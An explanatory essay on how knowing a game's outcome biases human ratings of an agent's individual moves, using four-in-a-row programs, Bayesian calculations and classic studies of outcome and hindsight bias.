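# How knowing the outcome affects human judgements of an agent's actions

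## Moves, games and what a rater can see

Knowing how a game or task ended can change how a person judges the actions that led there. Psychologists have studied this effect in how people judge doctors and gamblers, and it applies equally to people's ratings of game-playing programs, robots and software agents. Some of the change is reasonable, because a result is some evidence about the play that produced it, but some is bias, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

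Suppose a program plays four-in-a-row on a board 9 squares wide and 4 high. Two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four of their own in an unbroken line, in any direction, wins. A rater who knows that the program won a game marks each of its moves in that game good or bad. She also marks the same moves without knowing the result. She would have to do this first, or a similar rater would have to do it, because nobody can forget a result on request. If the two sets of marks differ, the moves can't be the reason, because they are the same in both cases and only the rater's knowledge of the result has changed.

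Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, had 69 people with no background in AI watch two programs play this game three times. After each move by one of the programs, while the game was still running, the participants wrote down any flaw they saw and what they would change. The researchers counted missed wins and missed blocks among the faults. The result was obvious once a game ended, because the four winning squares lit up in the winner's colour in the prototype on which the study built, as *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (2025) describes it. The study compared two versions of the screen and did not test hidden results against visible ones, so the rater who marks a game twice is an illustration and not one of its findings.

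### What makes a move good

The agent is the program, robot or person whose actions the rater judges. A trajectory is the full record of one game or task, including each situation, each action and what followed. The outcome is the final result, here a win, a loss or a draw. An action rating is a person's judgement of one action, not of the agent or the whole game. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes feedback on one action in one situation, a stretch of play, a complete episode and the agent's behaviour in general.

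To call a rating right or wrong, one needs something to compare it with. The action value, written Q(s,a), is the chance of winning after action a in situation s, given how play usually continues. V(s) is the chance of winning in that situation before the agent chooses, which comes to the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. The advantage is the difference between them:

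A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive if the move gives the agent better chances than its usual play from that position, and negative if it gives worse chances.

The clause about how play usually continues matters because the programs in these studies are far from perfect players. Uiterwijk (2019), in *Solving Strong and Weak 4-in-a-Row*, used a solver program to show that the player who moves first can force a win on this board. Between two perfect players, every position is already won, drawn or lost, with no chance involved. The programs in these studies instead estimate the probability of winning, losing and drawing for each of the 36 squares, and score each square as the win probability minus the loss probability. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, trained these estimates on games played out at random, ten for each available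 move, so the scores are rough action values at best. A rater who marks a move bad because its score on the screen is low is relying on the program's estimate, including any errors in it.

Two positions show how a move and a result can come apart. In one, the program has pieces on D2, E2 and F2 (letters for columns, digits for rows), its opponent holds C2, and G2 is empty. Playing G2 wins on the spot. The program plays A4 instead, the opponent overlooks the threat, and the program takes G2 on its next turn. It has won, and A4 was still a bad move. In the other position it is the opponent who has three in a row with one end open. The program blocks, which is the only sensible thing to do, and loses several moves later through an unrelated blunder. The block was still good. With invented numbers, the choices look like this:

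| Position | Move | V(s) | Q(s,a) | A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program has three in a row | Complete the row | 0.93 | 1.00 | +0.07 |
| Program has three in a row | Play elsewhere | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.28 |
| Opponent has three in a row | Block | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Opponent has three in a row | Play elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The values of V assume that the program completes its row in 80% of such positions and blocks in two thirds of them. The missed win has the worst advantage in the table, although the program still has a better than even chance of winning after it. After the block, which has the best advantage, the program wins only four games in ten. A rater who asked only whether the program went on to win would therefore mark each move wrongly more often than not.

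Decision analysts consider it elementary that "a good decision cannot guarantee a good outcome," as one of them, Edwards, put it (quoted in Baron and Hershey, 1988, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*).

### Why people rate moves at all

Counting wins is easier than rating single moves, but one reason to collect the ratings is to train a program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward, and Metz and colleagues note that this is slow when rewards are sparse. If the only reward comes at the end of a long game, the training method has to determine which actions contributed to it, which is the problem of credit assignment. A person who rates each move can supply some of the missing detail. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a related method, developers fit a model of reward to people's judgements and then train the agent against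 that model. In both cases, the ratings are useful only to the extent that they add information to the final score, and a rater who calls every move in a won game good adds none.

People also judge play to compare agents. Dodge and colleagues asked ten people to rank six versions of the four-in-a-row program, the original and five made by adding random noise to its neural network. To establish the true order, they ran a tournament of 1,000 games between each pair. The strongest version won 4,470 of its 5,000 games. Of its 530 losses, 25 were to the weakest version, which won only 48% of its games against a player that chose squares at random. Anyone who judged the two by the result of one of those 25 games would have ranked them the wrong way round. The moves might have corrected that impression, but the participants stepped through each game to its end before rating the two agents, so they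 rated whole agents knowing the outcomes.

A win can conceal faults. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes a language model that won a game of hidden information even though its beliefs during play were miscalibrated, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right. An evaluation that scored only the outcome would have missed this. Researchers looking for faults often have to choose when to ask about them. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played several games with two AI advisers and were asked after each game whether either adviser had at any point given a completely incorrect suggestion. The question was about single actions, but the players already knew how the game had gone when they answered it.

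Rating a move is a different task from predicting it, though studies of the same game use both. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, had 86 people guess which of the 36 squares the program would take next. The program's next move shows whether a guess was right, but nothing on the board shows as directly whether the move was good. A person who understands a program well can also predict its bad moves.

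### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and confirmation bias

Once the rater knows that the program won, any of three biases could distort her marks, and each concerns a different question.

Outcome bias means giving a result more weight in judging whether a decision was good than it deserves as evidence about that decision. Baron and Hershey tested for it by telling people everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the odds, so that the result gave them no further evidence about the decision.

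Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once you know it. The rater might wrongly feel that a loss was obvious from the fifth move on, even without calling any particular move bad.

A rater with confirmation bias looks for evidence, or interprets it, in a way that favours a belief she already holds, in this case that a winner played well. She might pass quickly over A4 in the example above, or decide that the player was preparing something.

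Confirmation bias requires an earlier belief. If the rater learns of the win before she goes through the moves, the win can serve as that belief and influence how she reads each one. If she hears who won only after judging every move, she may still change her marks, and outcome bias may be the cause, but confirmation bias could enter only if she went back over the game. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false note, supplied before the judging, overturned up to 40% of AI judges' correct verdicts, which gives some idea of how strong a belief planted in advance can be. The note was not a game result, so for human raters this is only an analogy.

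Using the result to judge a decision is not always bias. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, because a good result is then some evidence of good information. Four-in-a-row is slightly different because the whole board is in view. The rater has all the facts about the position but may be unable to work out where it leads. A win helps her a little with that, and we can calculate how much it should help.

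### Three ways to run the experiment

A researcher measuring these effects has to decide what to vary between groups of raters, and whether the raters judge single moves or the agent as a whole. A finding about one kind of judgement does not carry over to the other, because a win is direct evidence of the agent's strength but much weaker evidence about any single move.

One option is to vary only the result. Baron and Hershey described a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that had an 8% risk of death. The patient recovered in one version and died in the other. The decision and the odds were the same in both, so a consistent difference between the ratings has to come from the result. It counts as outcome bias because the raters had all the relevant information. In the original experiment, each participant judged both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier answers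 and repeated them. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, did not have each participant judge both versions.

In an experiment that varies only the result, nobody rates the decision without knowing a result, so researchers cannot tell whether success raises the ratings, failure lowers them, or both. The method is also awkward to apply to a real game, where a win and a loss normally come from different moves. The researcher has to cut off the record of the game at some point and attach two different endings, or use a game in which luck decides the result.

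The researcher can instead vary whether raters see the result. Fischhoff's 1975 experiment on hindsight, as Baron and Hershey describe it, used this design. People who knew how a story ended estimated the probability that others would give to that ending, and their estimates were higher than those of people who didn't know it. For four-in-a-row, one group would rate the moves knowing the result, and another would rate the same moves from a record that stops early, because the last few moves give the result away. This comparison is the most direct way to answer the practical question, since it measures how a visible result changes action ratings, separately for won and lost games. It doesn't by itself show how much of the effect is bias, because the two groups have different information and the group that saw a win may be right to rate some moves higher. To find out, the researcher needs an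 independent estimate of each move's action value, for example from a large number of playouts, and can then check whether seeing the result moved the ratings closer to that estimate or further from it.

The remaining option is to vary when raters see the result. Some learn it before the first move, and the rest learn it after watching all the moves but before marking any. Both groups have the same information when they give their marks, so a perfectly consistent rater would give the same marks in either group. A difference between the groups is therefore hard to explain as sound inference from the result. Confirmation bias is the obvious explanation, but attention could also explain it, since a rater who knows from the start that the program lost may search harder for the missed block and find it. Independent action values help distinguish the two here too, because a more careful search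 should bring the marks closer to those values, while interpreting the moves to fit the result should generally take them further away.

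## How much a win should change the rating of one move

A rater who cannot work out whether a move was good can reasonably use the result as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, determines how far the result should shift her opinion. To keep the arithmetic simple, call a move good if its advantage is positive and bad otherwise. Then

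P(good | win) = P(good) × P(win | good) / P(win)

P(good) is the probability she gave, before hearing the result, that the move was good. P(win | good) is how often the agent wins after a good move in such a position, and P(win) is how often it wins after any move there, good or bad.

Suppose a rater thinks a move is as likely to be good as bad, and that good moves lead to a win 52% of the time and bad ones 48%. Those figures are plausible for an early move in a long game, when both players still have many chances to make mistakes. The agent wins half its games overall, so a win should raise the rater's probability that the move was good only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.52 / 0.50 = 0.52.

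Near the end of a game, a single move can affect the result much more. If a move is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent wins 90% of the time after a good move and 30% after a bad one, it wins 60% of the time overall. A win then raises the probability that the move was good from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.90 / 0.60 = 0.75, and a loss lowers it to 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.125. The loss has the larger effect because the agent rarely loses after a good move but quite often wins after a bad one.

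The same rule is easier to use with odds. The rater multiplies her earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, P(win | good) / P(win | bad), which is about 1.08 for the early move and 3 for the late one. If she was 95% sure that the early move was good, her odds were 19 to 1, and a win raises them to 20.6 to 1, which moves her probability from 0.950 to 0.954.

| P(good) before the result | Wins after good moves | Wins after bad moves | P(good) after a win | P(good) after a loss |
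|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 52% | 48% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 0.95 | 52% | 48% | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 30% | 0.983 | 0.731 |

The last row shows why it is too simple to say that a confident rater should ignore results. If a move is decisive, a loss should make even a rater who was sure of the move doubt it.

Some methods for training programs rely on the same calculation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) judges an action by how much more probable the action becomes once the outcome is known. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, apply this to tasks that end in success or failure. In the notation for action values, their formula is

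P(a | s, win) = P(a | s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

In the invented four-in-a-row position, the opponent has three in a row. The program blocks in two thirds of such positions, V is 0.30 and Q for the block is 0.40. It blocked in 89% of the games it goes on to win and 57% of the games it loses, so assuming that it failed to block in a lost game would be wrong more often than right. The unknown here is the program's action, whereas a rater sees the action and is unsure of its value, but the algebra is the same.

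Zhu and colleagues pool many runs and estimate the chance of success in each situation so that they can tell useful steps from mistaken ones. On a set of simulated household tasks, their method raised the success rate by up to 24.6 percentage points over a method that gives every action in a run the same credit.

### One result has to cover many moves

A result that can only be a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the information an outcome carries about a whole trajectory is the sum of the information it carries about each step, given the steps before it. Because that sum is at most one bit for a win or loss, the more moves there are, the less the result can reveal about the average move.

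There is a rough limit to how much a win should raise the rating of one move. In four-in-a-row, a player fills at most 18 of the 36 squares. Suppose the player had an even chance of winning, each of the 18 moves was independently as likely to be good as bad, and the result carries equal information about each move. A win can then raise the probability that any one move was good from 0.50 to at most about 0.64. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents took about 64 turns on average. Under the same assumptions, the limit for 64 moves is 0.57. The probability for one decisive move can exceed these limits, but the result then carries less information about the other moves.

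These calculations all assume that we know how often wins follow good and bad moves, but records of past games do not always contain this information. Zhang proves this with a small example in which an agent has two options, always picks the one indicated by a hidden coin toss, and always succeeds. Option A might succeed whatever the coin shows, while option B succeeds only when the coin indicates it, or the reverse might be true. Option A is the better choice in the first case and the worse choice in the second, but the recorded actions and results are the same in both. So when the record omits something that affects success, even a perfect reasoner may be unable to tell from it whether an action helped or hurt.

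The remedy is to return to the same situation, including its hidden parts, and play out both actions many times. This is easy in four-in-a-row but much harder for an agent that has been working on a live website.

### What a win reveals about the player

A result can also be indirect evidence about a move. Strong players win more and play more good moves, so a win makes it more likely that the player is strong, and therefore that a move the rater has not examined is good.

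Suppose a strong agent plays good moves 80% of the time and wins 80% of its games, a weak one plays good moves 50% of the time and wins 30%, and the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. Suppose also that, for an agent of a given strength, the quality of this one move doesn't affect the result. That last assumption is unrealistic, but it separates the inference about skill from the move's direct effect.

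Before the result, the probability that an unseen move was good is 0.65, halfway between 0.80 and 0.50. After a win, the probability that the agent is strong is

0.50 × 0.80 / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.73

and the probability that the move was good is 0.73 × 0.80 + 0.27 × 0.50, or about 0.72. After a loss, the agent is strong with probability 0.22, and the move was good with probability 0.57. The win moved the rater's opinion of the agent by 23 percentage points and her opinion of the move by only 7.

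The 7 points apply to a move that the rater has not looked at. If she has assessed the move, she has less reason to change her rating because of the outcome. The agent's skill matters here only as evidence of the move's quality, and her own assessment is better evidence. Suppose her assessments are right 90% of the time, for good and bad moves alike, and she judges this move good. The probability that it was good is then 0.96 if the agent won and 0.92 if it lost. The gap between winning and losing shrinks from 15 points to less than 4, and it would be zero if her assessments were always right.

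Watching the rest of the game also narrows the gap between a move's rating after a win and its rating after a loss. Suppose the observer has reliably judged ten other moves and found eight of them good. Before she learns the result, she should put the probability that the agent is strong at 0.87, so a win can raise it less. The probability that an eleventh, unexamined move is good is then 0.78 after a win and 0.70 after a loss.

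In a real game, a win can raise the rating of a move both directly, because good moves help to win games, and indirectly, because a win suggests a skilled agent, which makes good moves more often. Adding the two shifts in rating would count some evidence twice, because some of a strong agent's extra wins come from its better moves. A correct calculation requires the rate of winning for each combination of skill and move quality.

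### When it is fair to judge by results

The numbers determine how much a result should count as evidence, but people disagree about whether raters should use results at all, and about whether they should use them only as evidence.

Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it. Actor Information is known only to the decision-maker, Judge Information only to the person judging, and Joint Information to both. In four-in-a-row, the board is Joint Information, the program's win estimates are Actor Information unless the screen displays them, and the result is Judge Information. Baron and Hershey think a result is most useful as a clue to what the actor knew when the judge has little other information, and especially when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people evaluating them. They think it reasonable for a judge who knows only the result to start by assuming that a disaster came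 from a bad decision.

The same two researchers, Hershey and Baron, later used this point to criticise other people's research. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, their 1992 paper *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?* objected that studies of judgement by outcomes had not shown that it was a bias. Lipshitz answered that the objection relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing that good decisions bring good results, this result was good, and so the decision was good. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study judgement by outcomes without deciding whether it is biased.

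That argument fails as a deduction, but it can be sound as a claim about probability if good results are more common after good decisions and the rater shifts the rating by the right amount. Lipshitz's other point is stronger, as long as nobody calls the measured effect a bias without knowing the correct shift.

Economists faced a similar problem with contracts. An employer who cannot see how hard someone works may have to pay by results, although luck affects those too. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) proved the informativeness principle, which is that an extra signal can improve such a contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's action that the existing signals don't. The proof makes a technical assumption about how workers choose their effort, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a new condition for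 cases where that assumption may fail.

Under the principle, noise is no reason to throw a signal away. Even the win that moves a rater from 0.50 to 0.52 is informative, which looks like a good argument for showing raters the result. But the amount of information also limits the weight. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström gives the best contract for a worker who chooses between high and low effort:

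1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay for result x, u′ is the extra satisfaction from a little more pay, f_H and f_L are the probabilities of that result under high and low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. The fraction is the inverse of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If high effort stands for a good move and low effort for a bad one, the bracket is 0.08 for a win after the early move and 0.67 for a win after the decisive one.

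Some of his examples apply directly to raters. If precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the insured person should pay a fixed deductible, whatever the size of the loss. Likewise, a rater who knows that an agent lost may learn nothing more about its move from the margin of defeat. Under some probability distributions, a better result can even be evidence of a worse action. As the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* explains, tying a manager's pay to her firm's share price alone rewards good luck and punishes bad luck, so it is better to compare the price with those of similar firms. A rater could similarly ask how other agents fared from the same position.

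The analogy between pay and ratings has a limit. In Holmström's model, the employer already knows that the worker will choose high effort, because the contract makes it worthwhile. Yet she pays as if she were inferring effort from the result, which Holmström himself finds surprising. The payments exist to maintain the incentive, so it can be right to pay by results even when it would be wrong to judge by them. If the employer could observe the action itself, she could require the right one and would not need to make pay depend on luck. A rater who can see a move and work out its value is in much the same position.

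Another defence of judging by results, which does not depend on evidence, is that people may be responsible for what happens as well as for what they choose. Philosophers discuss this as moral luck. For example, many people blame a careless driver who hit somebody more than an equally careless driver who got home safely. Baron and Hershey cite a 1966 experiment by Walster in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. They don't count this as outcome bias, because severe damage can be a clue to negligence, and punishing by consequences may set a clearer precedent for others even when the judge knows exactly what the driver knew.

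For action ratings, this objection is mostly about the wording of the question. "How much is the program to blame for the loss?" is partly about the loss, so a rater who lets the result affect her answer has made no obvious mistake, but "Was this a good move?" is about the choice. People seem to accept this distinction when asked about it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their participants whether they ought to consider outcomes when evaluating decisions. Seven said no and one was unsure. Yet those seven had violated their own standard by giving higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

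### Signs of bias

One sign of bias is a shift in rating larger than the calculated one. Suppose good early moves lead to wins 52% of the time and bad ones 48%, and a win raises a rater's probability that a move was good from 0.50 to 0.70. She has treated the win as having a likelihood ratio of 2.3, when the actual ratio is 1.08. Part of the excess might arise because she inferred from the win that the player was skilled, so a researcher has to allow for that before calling the remainder bias.

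A test of whether raters overreact to a win needs them to give probabilities, or at least ratings on a fine scale. Suppose a hundred raters each think there is a 49% chance that a move was good, and each has to mark it good or bad. They all mark it bad. If learning of the win raises their estimates to 51%, as it should, they all change their marks to good even though nobody has overreacted.

A shift in the rating is also a sign of bias when the rater already knows the action's value. If she knows that blocking wins 40% of the time and that the program's usual play from there wins 30%, the block has an advantage of +0.10 whether or not the program won this game. Baron and Hershey's heart operation, with its stated 8% risk of death, is a similar case. People may not believe the stated number, but Baron and Hershey still regard the resulting judgement as biased unless the judge has a good reason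 for disbelief. Someone rating a game-playing program may well have one. A win rate from ten random playouts has a standard error of up to 0.16, so she would be right to treat it as only a rough guide. With 1,000 playouts the error is at most 0.016, so she has much less reason to doubt the figure.

The clearest sign of outcome bias is a change in a move's rating when chance alone decided the result. If two programs stop halfway through a game and a coin toss decides the winner, a win is equally likely after good and bad moves, and for strong and weak players. Both likelihood ratios are exactly 1, so the win should not change the rating, even if nobody knows how good any of the moves were. Several experiments have used sport or games of chance to get close to this condition.

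Most games mix chance with choice, so it helps to separate the two. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) show that a result equals the value of the starting position, plus the advantages of the agent's actions, plus any changes in value caused by something other than the agent. In the four-in-a-row game where the program missed an immediate win, the position was worth 0.93. Playing A4 lowered the value by 0.28. The opponent then overlooked the threat, which raised it back to 0.93 without any contribution from the program. Completing the row added the last 0.07, for a total of 1, a win. A rater who gives A4 any credit for the win is therefore crediting the program for its opponent's mistake.

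A chance outcome can still be useful evidence for later decisions. Baron and Hershey had students imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards, where a red card would win money for both of them. One deck was half red, and the proportion in the other was unknown. For someone who began by thinking every proportion equally likely, drawing a red card from the unknown deck should raise the chance of another to two thirds, which is a reason to stay with that deck. A black card should lower the chance of red to one third, which is a reason to switch. The classmate switched in both versions of the story, so the one who had lost made the better second choice. The students were more willing to let the winner decide for them.

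## How knowing the result alters a judgement

The students who preferred the winning classmate had no good reason to, so something other than sound inference must have influenced them. Knowing the result may change a rating directly, even if the rater knows the odds. It may change what she thinks the odds were, or make her more inclined to report good play. If she learns the result early enough, it may change what she notices while watching.

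### When the rater already knows the odds

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical cases and had them rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). A physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation averaged 0.85 when the patient recovered and −0.05 when he died. Across the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the 140 matched pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest.

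The gap did not appear in one pair of cases, where a physician ordered a test that was too inaccurate to be useful, then treated the patient despite a negative result. The students rated the decision to order the test at 1.15 when the treatment worked and 1.20 when it failed. In other cases, the physician chose between two equally good tests and operated for whichever disease the test indicated. On average, they rated the choice of test at about −0.1 when the operation succeeded and −1.3 when it failed. Baron and Hershey do not discuss this contrast. Possibly, a failed operation made the students suspect that the chosen test had indicated the wrong disease, while the useless test obviously had no effect on the treatment. People may let a result influence their view only of decisions that could have caused it, although 20 students are too few to establish that.

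Aiyer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance for the replication *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient had made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. In standard deviations of the ratings (Cohen's d), the gaps were 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. The two designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but the effect did not depend on people seeing both versions. People also disagreed more about the failures. The standard deviation of the physician's ratings was 1.55 after failure and 0.84 after success.

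Unlike the students whom Baron and Hershey questioned, most people in the replication thought that outcomes should count, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 leaned the other way, and they still rated successful decisions at 1.71 and failed ones at 0.96, so outcomes do influence some people who think they should not. The majority's ratings are still outcome bias, because these raters knew the odds. However, a researcher cannot assume that raters will regard the effect as a mistake once someone points it out.

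*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the heart case with a much larger sample. It was one of more than 500 survey questions put to 2,058 Americans to build AI simulations of them. People told of a success rated the physician's decision 1.66 on average, and people told of a failure rated it 0.88. About four weeks later, the same people answered the same version again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The reported test statistics imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6 the first time and 0.5 the second.

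The two versions differed in more than the result. People who read that the operation succeeded also read that 8% of patients die from it, while those who read that it failed saw a figure of 2%. In the online copy of the final questionnaire, the operation also raises the patient's life expectancy from 65 to 70 in *Block: Outcome bias - success*, but from 65 to 75 in *Block: Outcome bias - failure*. The paper's appendix has 70 in both.

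The patient is 55 and could expect to live 10 more years without the operation. If the higher life expectancy applies to people who survive the operation, the decision that succeeded gave him an expected 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years. The decision that failed gave him 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 years under the appendix's wording, or 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 under the questionnaire's. The failed decision was therefore the better choice under either wording, but people still rated it lower. This mismatch between the cases makes the study a poor measure of the size of outcome bias, though it probably narrowed the gap in ratings. It could instead have widened the gap if some people found a death at 2% risk so surprising that they suspected the physician had missed something.

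A medical case always leaves room for that suspicion, so Baron and Hershey also used bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200 instead, they still rated his choice higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

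The bias also affects judgements of the person who made the decision. In another experiment, students predicted a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, knowing that other hospital staff had performed the operation. Baron and Hershey left out anyone who thought the outcome should count. The remaining students rated decisions with good outcomes 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale, and rated the physicians who made them 3.4 points more competent. Both effects were small, but students who showed more bias on one scale generally showed more on the other, with a correlation of 0.85.

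In the card-deck experiment, 29 students read that their classmate had started with the unknown deck and won. Of these, 13 became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Both experiments measured opinions of the decision-maker as a whole, not of a single action, and in both the result was no evidence of skill.

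Asking raters whether the result influenced them is not a reliable check. Only one of the students whose willingness changed in the biased direction gave the outcome as a reason for her opinion of the classmate. Baron and Hershey questioned eight students after the first experiment. Four denied taking outcomes into account, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people keep judging by results out of habit, even when they know everything relevant. Some participants seemed to regard luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions."

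### When the result changes the odds

Someone rating a move usually has to estimate the odds for herself, and hindsight bias can affect that estimate. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this bias. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage. The others were in four groups, and each group also read a final sentence giving a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four groups received a false result.

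English-speaking students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons across four events, and in all of them people who had been told an outcome rated it as more probable than people who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was generally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

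Fischhoff admits that this experiment alone does not prove an error. A result can teach us about the situation that produced it, and nobody knows the correct probability of a British victory in 1814. The other two experiments avoid this problem because they have a correct answer. Fischhoff gave a new set of students the result but asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their answers should have matched those of students who never saw a result, but they rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average, nearly as large a gap as before. In the last experiment, students guessed the answers of other people who didn't know the result, and the gap was 8.7 points. People could not set the result aside even when asked to, and they assumed that others would have expected it too.

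Direct replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), who also studied symptoms of depression, did not replicate the bias. The wider literature supports the bias but shows a smaller effect. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 95 studies. An earlier meta-analysis by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

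How much this matters for action ratings depends on how the rater uses her estimates. In the invented four-in-a-row position, the block raised the program's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.40. Suppose the program then loses, and hindsight doubles the odds of a loss in the rater's mind, as it did on average for Fischhoff's students. Her estimate of the program's chance of winning falls from 0.30 to 0.18 for the position before the block, and from 0.40 to 0.25 for the position after it. The block's advantage shrinks from +0.10 to +0.07. She now underestimates the program's chances in both positions, but she still considers the block a good move.

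The block looks bad only if hindsight affects the two estimates unequally. If she remembers that the position was worth 0.30 but now thinks the block left the program with only 0.25, the block's advantage becomes −0.05. This could easily happen if she considers how likely the program was to lose after the block but not after the alternatives. Hindsight bias therefore doesn't necessarily make action ratings wrong. To find out whether it does, a researcher would need to ask raters to estimate the position's value before and after the move, as well as to rate the move.

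### Readiness to report good play

A result can also change what people report having seen. In *Attribution of the "causes" of performance*, Staw (1975) had small groups forecast a company's sales and earnings from financial data, then told each group at random that it had done well or badly. Members who believed their group had done well described it as more cohesive, more motivated and better at communicating. Staw was criticising research that had found better teamwork in successful organisations by asking their members, who may have inferred the teamwork from the success. His participants were rating their own groups, so pride may have affected their ratings. They also rated the group in general rather than any single action.

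Martell and Willis (1993), in *Effects of observers' performance expectations on behavior ratings of work groups*, asked outside observers about specific behaviours. An observer who believes that a group did well may report more good behaviour because the belief changed her memory, or because it made her more willing to answer yes when she is unsure. Counting her yes answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

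Signal-detection analysis tries to separate them by including behaviours that never occurred. Researchers compare the hit rate H, which is how often the observer says yes to something that happened, with the false-alarm rate F, which is how often she says yes to something that didn't. They then calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The first quantity, d′, measures how well she tells real behaviours from invented ones. The second, c, is her criterion, or how much evidence she requires before saying yes, and a lower value means she says yes more readily. With invented figures for reports of effective behaviour:

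| What the observer believes | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group did badly | 70% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The group did well, and she says yes more readily | 80% | 42% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| The group did well, and she remembers more accurately | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Martell and Willis concluded that news about a group's performance affected observers' judgements mainly by changing their criterion for reporting a behaviour. Observers were more willing to attribute effective behaviour to a group they thought was successful, whether or not the behaviour had occurred.

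This evidence is useful, but the method can miss some distortions of memory. If good news makes all effective behaviours feel more familiar, including those that never happened, hits and false alarms rise together, as they would if the observer had become less strict. A distortion of memory that affects real and invented behaviours equally can therefore appear as a change in c.

The same analysis works for move ratings if the researcher has independent action values. A hit is a good move that the rater marks good, and a false alarm is a bad move that she marks good. Memory matters less here because the rater can keep the board in view, but her criterion for calling a move good may still change, and some change is reasonable. If a win should raise the probability that an early move was good only from 0.50 to 0.52, the usual model implies that a rater who starts at 70% hits and 30% false alarms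 should go to about 73% and 33%. A rater who went to 80% and 42% would have overreacted to the win.

### Reading the moves to fit the result

Confirmation bias starts earlier, while the rater is still examining the play, and one form of it is selective search. A rater who knows that the program lost may search its moves for the blunder and stop once she finds a candidate. A rater who knows that it won may look for the clever move that set up the victory and never check whether the program missed a quicker win. Both could assess every move they examine correctly and still give a misleading account of the game, because the result influenced which moves they examined.

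The other form is selective reading, in which the rater looks at the move in question but interprets it according to the result. Suppose the program plays in an empty corner, far from the other pieces. This looks like preparation for a second line of attack after a win, but like a wasted turn after a loss. Selective reading requires an ambiguous move. Blocking an open three in a row, for example, has an obvious purpose and is hard to interpret any other way.

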